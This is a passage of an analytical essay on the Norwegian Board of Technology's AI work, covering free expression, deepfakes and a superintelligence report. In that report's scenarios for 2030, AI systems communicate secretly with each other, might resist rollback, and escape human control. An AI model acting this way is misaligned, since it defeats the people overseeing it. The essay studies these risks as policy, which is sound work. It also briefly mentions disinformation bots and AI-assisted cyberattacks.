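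Legitimacy also depends on who reviews the reports. At the German parliament's technology assessment office, a group of members of parliament comments on each report and approves it by consensus, so they could catch an error or slant introduced by a language model. No politician approves the Norwegian Board's reports, so its staff and outside experts have to catch these problems. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (2026), by Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues, describes the German office's own experiments.

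### How far the results apply

The project managers were judging their own work, and people can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them because they notice the quick first draft more than the half hour of corrections afterwards. The office had eight people, so each probably reported on several tasks, and one enthusiast or sceptic could have skewed a good part of the results. A stronger test would have timed staff on similar tasks with and without AI, and had outsiders grade the work without knowing which tasks had used AI. Still, the Board found less than it had hoped for, so wishful thinking is less likely to explain the result.

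The Board had planned to publish the study in the first half of 2025, but it came out in May 2026, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones staff tested. The Board calls the findings preliminary for this reason and intends to keep experimenting. The study's conclusion about productivity is the most likely to be out of date, but better models don't change who is responsible for the advice the Storting receives.

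The Board's office also differs from most of the public sector because its staff write only a handful of long reports a year, each on a new subject. A welfare agency handles the same kinds of letters and applications thousands of times, so a small saving on each could add up to far more than any saving the Board could notice in its own work. But those letters contain personal data, and a mistake may cause somebody to lose a benefit. The agency would have to run its own trials, preferably starting where the consequences are small, as the workshop participants advised.

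## Analyses of free expression, democracy and superintelligence

The Board reasons from law, past cases and other countries' experience on questions such as what the state may lawfully do about a fake video and who should control a machine smarter than any person. A citizen workshop cannot settle the first question, and trials in an office of eight reveal little about the second. The Board often does this work with Norway's national human rights institution, NIM. In December 2025 they published a report on superintelligence, their fourth joint report in four years. Neither that report nor their 2023 report on free expression lists Barland as a project leader.

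### Generated content and the freedom to speak

In 2022 a Norwegian commission on freedom of expression concluded that the internet had become basic infrastructure for public debate. ChatGPT came out shortly afterwards, too late for the commission to cover. Teknologirådet and NIM tried to add that analysis in *Generativ kunstig intelligens og ytringsfrihet* (2023). Hanne Sofie Lindahl led the work for the Board, and Cecilie Hellestveit and Vidar Strømme for NIM.

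Generative AI can widen free expression. Someone who struggles to write Norwegian can use a chatbot to submit an argument to the local paper, and synthetic speech can give people with impaired vision better access to public information.

The same tools make deception cheap. An anonymous developer spent 400 dollars on CounterCloud, an experiment that generated disinformation campaigns with invented journalists and adjusted the message to whatever spread best. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake conversation appeared in which the party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss election fraud with a journalist. He lost the election, but nobody can show that the fake conversation was the reason.

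Teknologirådet and NIM also worried that fakes would erode people's trust in genuine material. Once everyone knows that any video may be fake, a politician caught on a real one can deny it, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. They reported that people had put watermarks meant for AI content on true information to discredit it. This weakens the case for using labels to restore trust, because a label that anyone can forge can also cast doubt on genuine material.

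The state has two duties that can conflict. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, it may restrict expression only if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate and the restriction is necessary in a democratic society. A claim's falsehood alone is not enough to justify a restriction. But section 100 of Norway's Constitution obliges the state to facilitate an open and enlightened public debate, so it cannot ignore fakes that ruin that debate.

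Teknologirådet and NIM thought the state could probably treat machine-made falsehoods more strictly than human ones. The Constitution protects expression because it serves the search for truth, the free formation of opinion and democracy. Even a false claim can help the search for truth by provoking someone to refute it, but a language model has no commitment to the truth. The two bodies concluded that only people hold the right to free expression. Generated text is protected indirectly, when someone uses it to speak or wants to read it, and the authorities have more freedom to stop content with no person behind it.

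But a person is nearly always behind machine-generated content. In one of their own examples, the model GPT-4chan posted 30,000 hateful messages on a web forum in one day, but somebody had trained it to do so. They also held that people may receive information whatever its origin and whether or not it is true, which protects most generated content through the reader's rights. They admitted that the boundary between human and machine expression will be very hard to draw and that attention will shift to the content itself. This leaves the law mostly unchanged, since the state must still forbid incitement to hatred or violence however it was written, and still has little room to forbid ordinary falsehoods.

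This helps to explain why none of the seven measures is a general ban on false content. Teknologirådet and NIM proposed:

- developing tools to verify where content comes from
- requiring watermarks on generated content
- holding platforms to account
- improving people's ability to judge sources
- considering a psychological defence like the one Sweden set up in 2022
- supporting edited media
- influencing international norms

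They acknowledged that these tools have technical weaknesses. A screenshot defeats PhotoGuard, an MIT tool that protects pictures against manipulation, and OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI-generated text because it was too inaccurate.

The advice on platforms is the most convincing. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Norway had not yet adopted, requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and explain why they remove posts, whether made by a person or a machine. Teknologirådet and NIM wanted Norway to examine whether it needed further rules of its own. Citing the Norwegian Media Authority, they argued for tackling the algorithms and advertising money that spread disinformation before deleting individual posts. This approach avoids having to decide who wrote each post and reduces the risk of removing lawful opinions.

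The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has since addressed the same question for its member states. In Norway, Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet's later *Ytringsberedskap* is a national strategy for open and enlightened public debate, an aim it shares with section 100. The Norwegian Board of Technology returned to free expression in *Social Media, Freedom of Expression, and National Security* (2024), which used a possible American ban on TikTok to examine how states weigh security against human rights.

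### Common advice from 19 institutions

EPTA has published two reports on AI since ChatGPT appeared. Tennøe represented the Norwegian Board of Technology on the editorial team for the first, which EPTA presented in Barcelona in October 2023. The network had asked members of parliament in its countries what they thought about generative AI. They mentioned more dangers for democracy, especially disinformation, than benefits. Some, including Norwegians, asked whether their country needed its own language model. The Board's chapter covered generative AI and democracy in Norway and described its effort to involve citizens and interested parties in its future advice. The Board followed up on this effort with the 2024 workshops.

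The second report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, was the basis for the Storting conference in October 2024. According to the Norwegian Board of Technology, it covered elections, public services and national sovereignty. The Board says the report is meant to help parliaments benefit from AI while safeguarding democratic principles, and that it offers policy examples and recommendations. Nineteen member organisations contributed.

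The joint report's common recommendations are for parliaments in general, whereas the Board's advice to Norway is in its twelve recommendations from the same year. The two are hard to separate completely, because the Board led the joint report and was already working on its three themes in Norway. Support from 19 institutions in different political systems gives the common recommendations some weight, but less than 19 separate studies reaching the same conclusion would.

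### What superintelligence means and how likely it is

The superintelligence report deals with a much more distant future. Lindahl and Joakim Valevatn led it for the Board, and Hellestveit, Strømme and Vetle Seierstad led it for NIM. Teknologirådet and NIM (2025) define superintelligence as machine intelligence above the human level, whereas artificial general intelligence is roughly at that level. Such a system would act on its own, work across all fields and improve itself. The report's three variants come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a system may think like a person but much faster, coordinate many intelligent systems that together outperform people, or reason in ways that people cannot. A program that plays the board game Go better than any human but can do nothing else does not qualify. The report leaves aside whether machines could be conscious, since a system could outperform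 people without having experiences.

They give no probability of their own but cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. As they summarise it, the researchers put the chance of machines surpassing people at most kinds of task at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might follow general intelligence in only a year. Others expected shortages of energy, chips and data to slow progress.

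Teknologirådet and NIM also cite measurements by the research organisation METR. In 2020, AI could handle tasks that take a person about 15 seconds. By early 2025 it could handle tasks that take about an hour, and the length had doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached eight hours by December 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that take a person a day or more. These results support the view that progress is fast, but they don't show that it will continue all the way to superintelligence.

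Earlier that year, the Board had been bolder, writing in *Tech Trends for the Norwegian Parliament 2025* (2025) that general intelligence "may be just a few years away". According to its *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence*, the Board also planned a project on what general intelligence would mean for Norway, to run from May 2025 to October 2026.

### Four versions of 2030

Human rights law assumes two parties, the state and its citizens. Because the state has power over its citizens, it must respect their rights and provide services such as education and health care. Teknologirådet and NIM argue that superintelligence would add a third party, which could act but might not be under the control of either. They explore the consequences through four scenarios for 2030 that differ in who is in charge. All four assume that a race between the United States and China has led to superintelligence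 by then, so none is evidence that this will happen.

In the first scenario, companies have control. Norway buys access to American or Chinese systems, health queues shrink and municipalities use less energy. But the suppliers run the systems from abroad, disclose little about how they work and give no guarantees. Norwegian courts have no jurisdiction over the suppliers, and people's rights depend on the terms of a contract.

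In the second, states have control. Norway uses part of its oil fund to start a national AI company, whose system advises on everything from budgets to welfare. Services improve, but the police begin to intervene before people have committed serious crimes. Rivalry with other states becomes a reason for ever more surveillance, and the Storting and the courts struggle to restrain a government that has this system.

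If a foreign company controlled the municipality's benefits chatbot, the municipality would be responsible for the wrong answer about savings but might never learn what caused it. If the state controlled the chatbot, officials could investigate the mistake, but the same system might also have the woman's bank records, medical history and messages.

In the global control scenario, American and Chinese intelligence services find that their countries' AI systems have been communicating on their own and have made identical discoveries from both countries' secret data. Alarmed, the great powers set up a common control body, partly roll back the most advanced models and forbid systems to change their own code without human involvement. Norway appoints an AI ambassador and works with its Nordic neighbours on a "social democratic superintelligence". This is the best of the four outcomes for human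 rights, but it depends on rivals agreeing in time and the systems not resisting the rollback.

In the last version, nobody has control. Open and leaked models have spread to thousands of users, including criminals. One system invents an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, and other people use the same model to make resistant bacteria. The state can no longer protect people, and the rich buy their own protection.

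### Losing control to machines, companies or states

Teknologirådet and NIM give more weight to people misusing power than to machines escaping control. Three of their six conclusions concern companies or states becoming too powerful, or Norway becoming too dependent on commercial systems. Only the last conclusion is mainly about whether people can keep control of complex AI. Systems begin to act on their own in the last two scenarios, but even when nobody is in control, most of the harm comes from people and groups using superintelligence against each other.

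The emphasis on who controls superintelligence suits a human rights institution, because courts can judge states but not machines. But it assumes that somebody can control superintelligence, which the most worried researchers doubt. The report mentions their warnings of human extinction, but none of its scenarios ends that way, and its chapter on rights has no section on the right to life. It also conflates two documents from 2023, an open letter that called for a six-month pause and a statement that compared the risk of extinction to pandemics and nuclear war.

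The case for state control is also weaker than it looks. Teknologirådet and NIM argue that whoever controls the technology must be a legal subject that can be held to account. But companies are legal subjects too, and states already have a duty to protect people from them. In the first scenario, Norway lacks jurisdiction and bargaining power, and it might gain some of both by cooperating with the EU, without owning a superintelligence.

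*Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights*, the English summary of the Norwegian Board of Technology's report, calls the responsible development of powerful AI "an urgent democratic challenge". The report warns against letting critical services depend on commercially controlled systems. It favours international rules, systems that outsiders can check, and proper enforcement of existing and new laws. But it makes few concrete recommendations for Norway and gives no ministry a task or a deadline, so it falls short of Tennøe's own standard that advice should specify who does what.

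### Is superintelligence a distraction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor provide the strongest objection in the report. They regard AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually, because organisations face practical obstacles and need time to adopt it. They see no empirical basis for expecting an intelligence explosion. On this view, talk of superintelligence distracts from existing problems such as data security, copyright and the concentration of power. Teknologirådet and NIM partly agree, noting that hype benefits both companies seeking money and critics seeking regulation.

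They reply that control matters even if superintelligence never arrives, because losing control of increasingly autonomous systems could do serious harm. They point to a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese hackers used its models against Western companies and public bodies with little human involvement.

The reply holds for much of the advice. A municipality that cannot inspect its supplier's system has a problem today, and Norway would be wise to avoid that dependence even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. But the reply doesn't justify the choice of subject, since the Board could have given the same advice in a report on existing systems. The better justification is that some measures, such as an international agreement on what AI may do without human approval, take years to negotiate. AI also does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories,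 which makes self-improvement harder to dismiss than it was in 2025.

### AI security becomes government policy

The 2024 expert group recommended that Norway strengthen its capacity to analyse threats from AI and develop positions on global governance. By October 2026 the government was working on both. Urke (2026) reports in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that it had started on a new strategy for AI and AI security and had recently gathered views from specialists and others in the field. Researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats.

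The government also intended to use their views to follow up an international appeal on AI by Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, welcomed Norway's initiative for international control. The appeal comes much earlier than Norway's effort in the Board's third scenario, in which the country tries to mediate between the great powers only after they have lost control of their systems.

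The Board had raised the subject more than two years earlier. But Urke reports that the appeal followed warnings from AI company leaders, developers and researchers that the technology could become hard to control, and those warnings probably mattered more. The strategy was still at an early stage, so it was too soon to tell whether it would give Norway the capacity the expert group had asked for. The Norwegian word *sikkerhet* means both safety and security, so the strategy could deal with hostile use of AI, systems that escape human control, or both.
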